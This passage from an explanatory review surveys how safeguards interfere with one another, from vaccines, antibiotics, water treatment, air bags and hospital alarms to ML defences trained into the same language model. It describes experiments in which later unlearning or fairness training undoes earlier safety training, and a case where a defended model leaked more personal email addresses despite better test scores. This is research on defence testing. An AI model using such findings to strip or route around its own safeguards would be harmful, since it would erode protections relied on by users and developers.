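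Birds in one enclosure breathe the same dust, so ten infected companions are weaker evidence than ten separate tests. But the result was the same for two strains, and it also appeared in another experiment, which used chicks that had inherited antibodies from vaccinated hens. When these chicks caught the most lethal strain, they lived long enough to infect all their companions, whereas chicks of unvaccinated hens infected none. In a test with commercial chickens, whose mothers had all been vaccinated, the strain spread to every companion. Vaccinating the companions as well protected them from death but kept them infectious for about two weeks longer.

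Read and colleagues concluded that vaccination is enough to keep these strains in circulation today, but did not claim that it had caused the strains to evolve. Poultry farming changed in other ways over the same period. For example, the lifespan of chickens raised for meat halved, which would itself favour a virus that spreads quickly even if it kills quickly. *Livestock disease resilience* likewise reports that direct evidence that vaccines drive viruses to become more lethal is still lacking. Read and colleagues also note that vaccination has greatly reduced the industry's losses from Marek's disease, and suggest adding measures that block transmission, such as better hygiene.

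A leaky vaccine can also benefit unvaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* tested the idea that vaccinated birds pass on a smaller dose of virus. In its experiments, unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill, and shed less virus, if the infected birds around them had been vaccinated. Vaccination can have both this benefit and the opposite effect, because it may reduce the dose passed on by strains that would spread anyway, but may also allow strains to spread that would normally kill their hosts first.

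Researchers disagree about whether this applies to people. Human vaccines have apparently not made diseases more lethal, but Read and colleagues answer that most of them block transmission, are not in widespread use or are recent. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* points out that lethal strains gain nothing from a vaccine that blocks transmission, because the virus cannot spread from vaccinated hosts. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, question the theory's heavy reliance on the assumption that the host's death limits the spread of lethal strains, and they examine other possible limits. Their objection matters for many human diseases. If an infection kills one patient in a thousand, preventing every death hardly changes how long the average patient is infectious. Researchers cannot settle the question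 by experiment, because they cannot infect people with lethal strains. They can study how vaccination affects whole populations, but those effects need not involve evolution, as with rubella.

The chicken experiments raise the question of whether a safeguard that reduces damage without removing its source harms those who don't have it. For example, if large companies can absorb a type of computer attack, they may leave the attackers free to use it on smaller ones. But the trade-off that Read and colleagues studied depends on the virus needing a living host. An attacker still has a copy of a computer attack after it destroys its target, so lethal attacks face no similar natural limit that a safeguard could remove.

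### Antibiotics that weaken each other

Some antibiotics kill bacteria, while others only stop them from growing. Penicillin kills bacteria by disrupting the construction of their cell walls. A growing bacterium dies without new wall, but one that has stopped growing needs much less of it. A drug that halts growth can therefore interfere with penicillin by protecting bacteria from it.

In 1951 Lepper and Dowling reported on patients with pneumococcal meningitis, a bacterial infection of the membranes around the brain. Of the patients who received penicillin alone, 30% died, as did 79% of comparable patients who also received chlortetracycline, a drug that stops bacteria from growing. *Antibacterial therapy. I. Some general considerations in regard to strategy* (McHenry, 1970) reports these figures without group sizes, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance. If doctors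 tended to give the second drug to sicker patients, that would also explain part of the difference.

A later study at Los Angeles County General Hospital had a better design. Every patient with meningitis received ampicillin, a form of penicillin, and every second patient also received streptomycin and chloramphenicol, which halts bacterial growth. According to TIME's *infectious diseases trying too hard for the fast knockout*, 5 of 129 patients died on ampicillin alone (3.9%) and 13 of 111 died on all three drugs (11.7%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Bagnarello Monge's *Antagonismo entre drogas antimicrobianas* gives rates of 4.3% and 10.5%, probably from a later count of the same patients. Alternating patients is weaker than random assignment because staff know which treatment comes next and might influence who receives it. The study also could not show which of the two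 added drugs caused the harm.

Animal experiments help explain when the interference occurs. Bagnarello Monge describes a study of dogs with meningitis in which penicillin killed the bacteria quickly when given alone, before chloramphenicol, or at the same time, but worked much less well when given after it. In infected mice, penicillin and chloramphenicol together led to more deaths than penicillin alone, but not when researchers kept drug levels up for two or three days.

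Another mouse experiment involved a third layer, the animals' own white blood cells. Among mice with few of these cells, 90% survived when given gentamicin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria, but only 40% survived when also given chloramphenicol. In mice with normal white blood cells, researchers found no interference, presumably because the cells could destroy the bacteria that the weakened gentamicin did not kill.

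The body's own defences may also explain why the harm appeared in meningitis but not in some other infections. The fluid around the brain contains few white blood cells and antibodies when an infection begins, so the drugs have to do more of the killing. *Bactericidal versus Bacteriostatic Antibiotic Therapy of Experimental Pneumococcal Meningitis in Rabbits* (Scheld and Sande, 1983), a study of 112 rabbits, supports the view that a drug for meningitis must kill bacteria and not merely halt them. The immune system can do more in the lungs. *Lack of Interference of Aureomycin with Penicillin in Treatment of Pneumococcic Pneumonia* (Ahern and Kirby, 1953) reported no interference between penicillin and chlortetracycline (sold as Aureomycin) in pneumonia caused by the same type of bacterium.

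Modern trials have weakened the general rule that drugs that kill bacteria work better than drugs that only halt their growth. *Static vs. cidal*, a 2025 letter, counts 60 randomised trials that compared the two types. In 53 they worked equally well, in six the growth-halting drug was better, and in one it was worse. These trials did not test the two types in combination, so they do not contradict the meningitis results. But *Antibiotic killing of drug-induced bacteriostatic cells* reports that doctors do combine them for some hard-to-treat infections, often with some success, and advises judging each combination separately instead of relying on the drugs' categories.

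Of the four cases, antibiotics come closest to the software examples. One scanner can block the update that another needs, and researchers have found that training an AI model in a later defence can undo an earlier one. The timing differs, because bacteria may start growing again when a drug leaves the blood, whereas a change made by training lasts until someone changes the model again. The results in dogs still suggest testing two defences in both orders, where the order can vary. The results in mice suggest testing them with the other layers switched off, because a third layer that works well can hide interference between the first two.

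## Public-health and injury-prevention measures: population evidence

A leaky vaccine, one that does not fully block infection, can endanger unvaccinated chickens by helping lethal strains spread. The rubella vaccine blocks infection well and the virus has not become more lethal, yet vaccinating too few children can still put unvaccinated women at risk. A trial that followed children for a few years would miss this harm, because it falls on other people and takes more than a decade to appear. Researchers must look for it in national records and blood surveys, which cover many people but rarely include a proper comparison group.

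### Rubella in Greece

Rubella is usually mild, but infection early in pregnancy can cause miscarriage, stillbirth or congenital rubella syndrome, a group of birth defects that includes deafness, cataracts and heart disease. Before there was a vaccine, most people caught rubella as children and then had lifelong immunity, so most women were immune by the time they could become pregnant.

Around 1975, Greek doctors began giving one-year-olds a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, but the government had no plan to reach most children or to protect adolescents and young women. *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam, 1999) uses medical journals, conference papers and official records to reconstruct what followed. Vaccination coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. Blood tests showed that the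 share of pregnant women in Athens without immunity to rubella rose from 12% in the early 1970s to 36% in 1990–91.

A major rubella epidemic occurred in 1993. The average patient was 17 years old, compared with about 8.5 in the early 1960s, and 64% were 15 or older. Doctors then confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies, or 24.6 per 100,000 live births, and at least seven of them died within the year of the investigation.

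Vaccinating only some babies raises the age at which unvaccinated people are infected. Suppose everyone lives to 70, and one infected person would infect eight others if nobody were immune (R₀ = 8). If the virus circulates at a steady level, each case causes one new case on average, so one person in eight must be susceptible at any time. Without a vaccine, people are therefore susceptible for an eighth of their lives on average, or about 8.75 years. If doctors vaccinate half of all babies, the susceptible eighth of the population must come entirely from the unvaccinated half. Unvaccinated people then stay susceptible for twice as long, about 17.5 years on average.

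The next table gives the long-run number of infections per 1,000 girls born, assuming that all age groups mix evenly and the vaccine works perfectly from birth.

| Babies vaccinated | Infections at any age, R₀ = 8 | Infections at ages 20–39, R₀ = 8 | Infections at ages 20–39, R₀ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 91 | 220 |
| 25% | 748 | 111 | 185 |
| 50% | 490 | 110 | 116 |
| 60% | 381 | 97 | 76 |
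| 80% | 128 | 38 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an R₀ of 8, vaccinating a quarter of babies prevents a quarter of all infections but raises infections at ages 20 to 39 by about a fifth. Coverage has to pass about 63% before women of that age are safer than they were without the vaccine. With an R₀ of 4, any coverage helps, because many women already reach adulthood without having been infected and there is less natural protection to lose.

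More detailed models also find a threshold that depends on R₀. Lessler and Metcalf (2013), in *Balancing Evidence and Uncertainty when Considering Rubella Vaccine Introduction*, modeled a country with 33 births a year per 1,000 people and 60% vaccine coverage. Over 30 years, the vaccine would reduce congenital rubella there if R₀ was below 6.8 and increase it if R₀ was higher. Frey (2024), in *Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine*, also simulated 60% coverage. The long-run number of affected pregnancies per 1,000 births fell from 4 to 2 when R₀ was 3, did not change when it was 5, and rose from 1 to 2 when it was 7. An increase is therefore possible, despite the paper's title, but only after about 15 years of lower risk.

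It is less certain that this happened in Greece. Lambach, Silal and colleagues (2024) say only that the effect "may have been observed" there and in Costa Rica, in *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee*. Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella, and doctors searched for cases more thoroughly after the 1993 epidemic than after earlier ones. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues reply that an earlier epidemic of that size would probably have left some trace in the literature. Greek birth rates also fell during the 1980s, and in Frey's model that alone raises the number of affected pregnancies. Lessler and Metcalf think Greece probably had one very bad year within an overall decline.

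This is interference in the sense used earlier, because partial vaccination left some unvaccinated women without the protection that childhood infection would have given them later in life. The usual remedy is to vaccinate older children in a single campaign when the vaccine is introduced, so that they don't grow up susceptible.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to advise countries to reach 80% coverage with measles vaccine before introducing rubella vaccine. Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* that WHO's advisers dropped that condition in 2024. Waiting also risked more cases of congenital rubella syndrome. *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence* projects 1.03 million cases over 30 years in 19 countries if they go without the vaccine, and fewer than 60,000 if they introduce it with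 vaccination campaigns.

### Lead in Washington's drinking water

Residents of Washington, DC, also lost a protection that no engineer had listed as a safety layer. Utilities add chlorine to water to kill microbes, but chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products that may cause cancer. Many utilities have therefore switched to chloramines, compounds of chlorine and ammonia (Tibbetts, 2007, *Chloramine Catch*). Washington switched in November 2000 (DC WASA, *Water Agency Responds to Public Concerns about Lead*).

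Lead pipes connected many of the city's older houses to the water main. Over the years, chlorine, a strong oxidant, had turned lead on the inside of the pipes into a crust of lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves in water. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2007) found that the crust consisted mainly of this compound. Chloramines are weaker oxidants, and when they replaced chlorine, the lead dioxide was no longer stable. It changed into more soluble forms of lead, which entered the tap water.

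According to Water & Wastes Digest's *EPA Releases New Study Evaluating Causes for Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, EPA blamed the disinfectant, but also water that was too acidic and an increase in chlorine in the mid-1990s. The extra chlorine had probably helped the lead dioxide build up.

US utilities must act if more than 10% of sampled homes have over 15 parts per billion of lead in their water. In Washington, 68% of 6,170 tested addresses exceeded 15 parts per billion, according to *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004*. At the peak in early 2004, 10% of sampled homes had 59 parts per billion or more.

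Researchers disagreed about how much this harmed children. Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer, and his colleagues studied blood tests from a children's hospital. Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning* reports that before the rise, 0.5% of the infants and toddlers had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, then the official level of concern. In the second half of 2001, almost 5% did. Children's blood lead tends to peak in late summer, which could explain part of this tenfold increase, but hardly all of it. The children's blood lead levels also correlated with lead in the water of their home or neighbourhood.

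CDC had reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2004, when Brown, Blanton and colleagues reported only a small increase in blood lead and found nobody above 10 micrograms, even in the homes with the most lead in their water. But they tested those residents that year, after many had stopped drinking unfiltered tap water. In *Lead in Tap Water* (2011), the US Government Accountability Office criticised the report for an inaccurate statement and an incomplete description of its limitations.

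In *Association between children's blood lead levels, lead service lines, and water disinfection* (2011), Brown, Raymond and colleagues at the CDC studied about 64,000 children tested between 1998 and 2006. They found that children in homes with lead pipes were at greater risk of high blood lead when the city used chloramine alone than when it used chlorine. The risk was also lower after the utility added orthophosphate, which forms a new protective coating on the pipes. The city could therefore keep using chloramine by adding another safeguard to replace the one it had lost.

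Replacing only part of a home's lead pipe may have failed to protect children. Children in homes where the utility had done this were more than three times as likely to have over 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood as children whose homes had never had a lead pipe. Cutting a pipe can shake lead loose. But this comparison does not show that partial replacement was worse than leaving the whole pipe in place, since an intact lead pipe would also have put these children at some extra risk.

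Evidence from a North Carolina county suggests that Washington was not unique. In *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006) linked 7,270 of the county's blood-test records to housing and water data. Their analysis suggested that switching to chloramines raised blood lead, though less in newer housing. Weintraub, a critic, replied that utilities should control corrosion and remove lead pipes whichever disinfectant they use. That is sound advice, but it also means that a utility has to check its corrosion control when it changes disinfectant.

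### Air bags and rear-facing child seats

In a frontal crash, a rear-facing child seat supports an infant's head, neck and back together, so the weak neck doesn't have to stop the heavy head. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that child seats reduce an infant's risk of death in a crash by 71%. A passenger air bag protects an adult by inflating in about a twentieth of a second, before the adult's head reaches the dashboard.

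A rear-facing child seat and a passenger air bag conflict if a parent puts the child seat in the front. The back of the seat, with the infant's head just behind it, is then so close to the air bag that the bag hits it while still expanding. This can kill an infant in a minor crash that would have been harmless with the child seat alone.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety attributes more than 290 US deaths between 1990 and 2008 to front air bags that inflated in low-speed crashes. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children, most of them either in rear-facing seats or not wearing belts. Only the deaths in rear-facing seats resulted from an interaction between two safeguards, the seat and the air bag, because the air bag was an added hazard by itself for children without belts.

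NHTSA estimates that front air bags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, or about 170 for each death in the Institute's count, although the periods differ. The estimate of lives saved covers people aged 13 and over, so adults received most of the benefit, even though much of the harm was to children. As with the dengue vaccine, the overall benefit did not justify exposing the group at risk.

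The simplest remedy is to keep both safeguards but separate them. *Using Crash Outcome Data Evaluation System (CODES) to examine injury* notes that NHTSA advises all children under 13 to ride in the rear seat. Manufacturers also fitted less forceful air bags from the late 1990s, and later added sensors that can switch the bag off or reduce its force when a child is in the front seat. Some pickup trucks have no suitable rear seat, so regulators allowed a manual switch to turn the bag off.

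Death rates alone are a poor guide to the danger air bags pose to young children in the front seat. *Restraint use and injury in forward and rear-facing infants and toddlers* examined US crashes between 2008 and 2015 in which at least one person died. Among children under two, 19.6% of those in front died, compared with 13.7% of those in the rear. But 64% of the children who died in front had no restraint at all, which could explain the difference even if air bags had no effect. Investigators had to examine individual crashes to determine the air bag's effect.

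### Whether protected people take more risks

No one in these cases became less careful because of the safeguard, but the economist Sam Peltzman thought that drivers do. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he noted that engineering studies implied US road deaths would have been 20% higher without legally required safety devices such as seat belts. He concluded that more dangerous driving had offset virtually all of this benefit. His data over time suggested fewer deaths inside cars but more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. His comparison between states did not show this pattern.

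NHTSA estimates that a seat belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%, so belted drivers would have to crash about 80% more often, at the same severity, to lose the whole benefit. Pedestrian deaths are a more sensitive test of whether belts lead to more dangerous driving, because belts don't protect pedestrians and even a small increase in such driving should kill more of them.

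Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states that introduced seat-belt laws at different times. They found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, with no sign that it endangered people outside the cars. But it saved fewer lives than the government had predicted, possibly because the most dangerous drivers are the last to start wearing belts, which would limit the benefit even if nobody drove worse.

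In a small go-kart experiment, Streff and Geller (1988) found some compensation. Drivers who went from no belt to a belt increased their speed more than drivers who wore one throughout. But drivers who had a belt from the start drove no faster than those who had none. Compensation may therefore depend on noticing a change in protection, and could fade as the protection becomes familiar. Because the experiment took place on a go-kart track, it can't establish how much compensation matters on the road.

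*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no link between wearing a helmet and taking more risks, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported risk compensation. In one of those two, Gamble and Walker (2016) told 80 adults that they were testing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that wearing a helmet can affect a decision, but the experiment did not involve cycling. Most of the other studies observed real cyclists, but cautious people may be more likely to choose a helmet, which could hide some compensation.

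*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on face masks. It reports a randomised trial that promoted masks in half of 600 villages in Bangladesh, with more than 340,000 adults taking part. Mask wearing was 42% in the villages where masks were promoted and 13% in the comparison villages. More people also kept their distance in the mask villages (29%, compared with 24%), the opposite of what would be expected if people had compensated for wearing masks by taking less care. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests were about 9% lower in the mask villages. The reminders to wear masks may also have made people more cautious in general, so the trial measured the effect of the whole programme and not just the masks.

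*Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan and colleagues, 2021) estimates from phone location data that people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home, and went to restaurants more often, after US states made masks compulsory. The study did not measure whether the extra outings cancelled the protection from masks. States also tended to issue these orders while other rules and people's fears were changing, which makes the cause harder to isolate than in Bangladesh.

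This evidence conflicts with the theory mainly on the size of the effect. Peltzman expected compensation to cancel nearly all of the benefit, and Sagan's overcompensation hypothesis allows for it to exceed the benefit. The studies of belts, helmets and masks found small changes, no change, or more careful behaviour. One reason may be that people who wear a belt out of habit or because the law requires it aren't looking for a way to drive faster. The results are less relevant to a manager who installs a safeguard so that a plant can run closer to its limits, which is the situation that worried Rasmussen and Sagan.

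### Alarm fatigue

Safeguards have a clearer effect on behaviour when they keep interrupting people. Staff who hear many unimportant alarms may respond slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarms off. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. It is a form of masking, because the unimportant alarms hide the few that matter.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent on-screen messages. About 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Poorly chosen settings caused many of the unnecessary alarms.

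Heart monitors produce only some of the alarms in intensive care. Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms during 40 hours of observation in a Brazilian heart unit. Monitors produced 227, and drug pumps, ventilators and other machines produced 199. Each manufacturer can set its own device to miss as few problems as possible, but the same nurses have to respond to the alarms from every device.

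*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Such counts don't prove that alarms cause harm, because they don't establish whether fatigue caused each death or how many patients alarms saved. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) gathered more direct evidence by filming nurses in a children's hospital. Nurses responded more slowly when their patients had produced many unimportant alarms in the previous two hours, perhaps because they had lost trust in the alarms or were simply busier.

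Hospitals can reduce alarms considerably. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the heart-monitor settings on one ward, and audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. Staff reported no resulting harm, but a short pilot on one ward would probably not detect rare harms.

Randomised evidence is scarce and less encouraging. In a trial by Bonafide and colleagues (2018), some units in a children's hospital discussed the patients with the most alarms at daily safety meetings. Alarms fell for those patients, but the trial found no effect on units' overall alarm rates. In a systematic review, Paine and colleagues (2016) found that wider alarm limits and short delays before an alarm sounds might reduce the number of alarms, but the studies were weak and offered little evidence about patients' safety. It therefore remains unproven that fewer alarms save lives.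 Whether fewer alerts improve safety is also a question for people who approve AI agents' actions.

### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. If two careful nurses check independently, the second should catch most of what the first misses.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked them and 2.12 when two did. That is a reduction of 29%, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 extra checks. The researchers who ran the study doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in the state of Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. The hospital had four reported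 errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few reports, it could have missed even a large effect.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to say that having two nurses check leads to fewer errors than having one. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* points out that most of the studies did not establish whether the two checks were independent.

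Nurses who double-check a medication dose often don't do so independently. The first nurse may tell the second what the dose should be, which invites agreement. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls this a "primed" check. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons staff skip or shorten double-checks. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a double-check. More than 3,200 received a primed check and only ten an independent one. Errors were no less common for these doses than for those that one nurse checked.

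Staff may also skip most of the check. In a simulation involving opioids, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items (*Opioid Room of Horrors*). Some may have relied on their colleague, as Sagan's guards might, although a lack of time or training would produce the same result. The evidence for double-checking as hospitals now practise it is therefore weak, but researchers have hardly tested two truly independent checks.

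### Net effects and confounding

Population data can show the size of a safeguard's net effect. But other differences between people who have the safeguard and people who don't (confounding) can distort or even reverse the result.

Suppose nurses double-check only dangerous drugs, and this reduces errors with those drugs from 10 to 6 per 1,000. If ordinary drugs, with one check, have 3 errors per 1,000, the hospital's records will show twice the error rate with two checks as with one. Double-checking will look harmful although it prevents four errors in every ten. An analyst can correct for this by comparing drugs of similar danger, but only if the records describe the danger well.

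Random assignment avoids this problem, as it did for masks in Bangladesh. When it isn't possible, researchers can compare places that adopted a measure at different times, as Cohen and Einav did for seat-belt laws. Researchers couldn't make this comparison for rubella in Greece, because vaccination had spread gradually across the country while the birth rate was falling.

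## Experiments on defences trained into the same AI model

Researchers can avoid confounding without random assignment by copying an AI model exactly, applying a safeguard to one copy and comparing it with the other. Any difference then comes from the safeguard, apart from chance variation in training and testing.

The defences in these experiments are safeguards that developers add by changing the model itself. A language model works by multiplying and adding billions of stored numbers, called parameters, and it uses many of the same ones whatever the topic. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the model's performance on some measure. Because defences share parameters, adding a new one can alter those that an earlier one relies on. Guards outside the model do not change its parameters.

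Suppose that turning down one neuron, a small computing unit in the network, makes a model less likely to agree with a stereotype but more likely to agree that a clinic may share a patient's records. Training against stereotypes will tend to turn the neuron down, and later privacy training will tend to turn it up again.

### Predicting conflicts

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences affect risks other than the ones they target. They looked mainly at classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a classifier to resist images that an attacker has slightly altered to fool it. This training also makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because it widens the gap between the model's behaviour on examples it has seen and on new ones. The researchers conjectured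 that most such effects come from overfitting (doing much better on training examples than on new ones) and from memorising individual examples. From this they predicted two effects that nobody had studied, and their experiments supported both.

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) found that one rule for combining defences is unreliable. The rule is that two defences can work together if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). For example, an owner can watermark a model by adding odd examples to the training data, which later help to prove that a copy is stolen. Adversarial training acts at a later stage, but it can suppress the odd patterns and therefore the watermark.

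Their method, Def\Con, checks whether the later defence removes something the earlier one uses, or overrides its changes. It predicted the outcome of 30 untested combinations with a balanced accuracy of 86%, compared with 36% for the rule about stages. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for compatible and incompatible pairs, so random guessing would score 50%, better than the rule. Def\Con takes little compute because it requires no training, but the tests covered only classifiers.

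In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to language models: correcting facts, compressing a model so that it costs less to run, and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge. Only unlearning is a defence in the sense used here, but the results show how much the order of changes can matter. When they combined fact correction with an unlearning method called gradient difference, switching the order changed the success of the corrections by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. With another unlearning method, RMU, the difference was 0.01. General-knowledge scores could miss such effects. For one pair of changes, order altered the success of the corrections by 0.24 but left the general-knowledge score almost the same.

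Developers can also test their own models directly. Amulet, a Python library, collects attacks, defences and measures for this purpose.

### Side effects of single defences

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured how a defence against one risk affects others, using a procedure they call CrossRiskEval. They compared 32 defended models with undefended versions of the same models. They trained 18 of the defended models themselves, applying each of six defences separately to three small models, and used 14 that other researchers had published. Each defence targeted safety (harmful answers), fairness (stereotypes) or privacy (leaks of personal data), and they measured risks in the other two areas. False refusals counted as a safety risk.

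They ran each model five times with different random seeds, and left out comparisons in which the risk was very low to begin with and barely changed. Of the 166 comparisons that remained, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. If the defences had no side effects, about eight would have done so by chance. The other risk rose significantly in 83 comparisons, half of the 166, and fell significantly in 45.

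Whether a defence raised or lowered other risks varied with its purpose. Across the 18 models that the researchers trained, fairness defences raised other risks 22 times and lowered them 8 times, whereas safety defences raised them 9 times and lowered them 17 times. Privacy defences raised and lowered them about equally often.

Simple tests can miss these effects. One published model had been trained with Safe Unlearning to forget harmful answers. Its response to direct requests for private information did not change, but when the researchers showed it some real names and email addresses from Enron's emails and asked for others, it gave 60% more correct addresses than before the training. The smallest Llama model showed masking, in which a better score hides a leak. The same defence improved its score on direct requests by 31%, while leaks in the email test rose by 13%.

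Further training of any kind might disturb a model. To check this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and gave the original model a similar amount of training on school mathematics problems instead. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two by about a third as much as under the defence. The content of the defence therefore seems to matter, at least in those four cases.

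The significance tests cover chance differences between answers from the same trained model. Training the model again with the same defence might produce different side effects, and the tests do not measure that.

### One defence after another

Some of the same researchers then tested pairs of defences. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictEval, which applies two defences in sequence and measures how much of the earlier protection survives. The researchers used six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained every model on facts about fictitious authors, so that there was private information to remove, and then applied the following defences.

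| Defence | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | safety | trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones |
| CAT | safety | disturbs the internal form of harmful requests and trains the model to answer safely anyway |
| NPO | privacy | makes the answers about the fictitious authors less likely |
| RMU | privacy | scrambles the model's internal activity on those questions |
| Unbias | fairness | unlearns stereotypes and keeps associations that contradict them |
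| Task vector | fairness | makes a copy more biased, then subtracts that change from the model |

Each defence can follow any of the four that target a different risk. That gives 24 ordered pairs for each model and 144 in all.

The safety risk is the share of 404 harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, according to an AI judge. The privacy risk is how much of the private answers the model can still reproduce. The fairness risk is how far the model departs from an even preference between stereotyped sentences and their opposites.

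To measure lost protection, they define the relative regression rate:

relative regression rate = (risk after both defences − risk after the earlier one) ÷ (risk before either − risk after the earlier one).

On Llama-3.2-1B, DPO reduced the safety risk by 0.1865, from 0.6535 to 0.4670. NPO then raised it by 0.0425 to 0.5095, a difference of about 17 of the 404 requests. NPO therefore reversed 23% of DPO's reduction (0.0425 / 0.1865 = 0.23). If this rate were 1, the later defence would have undone all the earlier protection. A negative rate means that the later defence reduced the risk further.

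Meng and colleagues call a pair a conflict if the later defence lowers its own target risk but raises the risk that the earlier one had reduced. They found 57 conflicts among the 144 pairs: 30 when a fairness defence came first, 18 when a safety defence did and 9 when a privacy defence did. In 81 pairs the later defence strengthened the earlier protection, sometimes only slightly, and in 6 it made no difference. In the strongest case, DPO reduced the safety risk of Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 55%, and the task vector, which targeted bias, then reduced it to 19%.

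The appendix of *Defenses at Odds* gives enough scores to compare both orders on the same risk. The table shows the safety risk for DPO and NPO.

| Model | Neither | DPO only | NPO only | DPO, then NPO | NPO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 47% | 54% | 51% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70% | 53% | 69% | 41% | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 41% | 81% | 52% | 61% |
| Gemma-7B | 66% | 27% | 52% | 14% | 38% |
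| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 45% | 56% | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 55% | 64% | 54% | 44% |

Adding NPO after DPO raised the safety risk on two models and lowered it on four. Applying DPO first gave the safer result on four models, but on Llama-3.2-1B the opposite order halved the safety risk, with only a slightly higher privacy risk (7% instead of 6%). NPO's effect also depended on which defence came before it. On the same model, adding NPO raised the safety risk after DPO but lowered it after CAT, from 30% to 26%.

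### Interactions or ordinary side effects?

A conflict might just be a side effect that the later defence has on any model. We can check this by comparing the later defence's effect with and without the earlier one, as in the four-number test for the virus scanners. On Llama-3.2-1B, NPO alone lowers the safety risk by about 11 percentage points, but NPO applied after DPO raises it by about 4. The two effects differ by about 15 points, so the defences interact. A developer who had tested NPO only on the undefended model would have expected it to improve safety after DPO too.

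On Gemma-2-2B, the unlearning method NPO raises the safety risk by 24 points when used alone, but by only 11 when applied after DPO. It still reverses 70% of DPO's gain. NPO's usual side effect on that model is enough to explain the conflict, and the obvious remedy is to use a different unlearning method.

In 36 of the 57 conflicts, the later defence lowered the risk when applied alone but raised it when applied after the earlier defence. In another 13, it raised the risk when applied alone, but by less than it did in sequence. In the remaining 8, it raised the risk more alone than in sequence. The later defence's own side effects therefore cannot fully explain 49 of the 57 conflicts.

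Some of the 57 conflicts may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each pair only once. Any increase, however small, counts as a conflict. Of the 57, 26 reversed less than a tenth of the earlier gain, and the smallest reversed 0.04%. Meng and colleagues therefore present their count as a description of these runs, not as an estimate of how often the same pairs would conflict after retraining.

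CAT weakened the earlier fairness defence in all 12 cases, across six models and both fairness methods, reversing between 19% and 72% of the gain. This is the most consistent result, and it is harder to attribute to chance. Part of the effect could come from the fairness score, which measures distance from an even balance. Once a model is close to balance, a disturbance in either direction can only raise the score. But CAT alone moved the score by less than 4 points on every model, while CAT applied after a fairness defence raised it by as much as 18 points.

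CAT may undo the fairness defences simply because it retrains the model heavily. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 200 times DPO's, though the methods also differ in other ways. ConflictEval has no control like the mathematics training in CrossRiskEval, so it can't show whether an equal amount of harmless training would have had the same effect.

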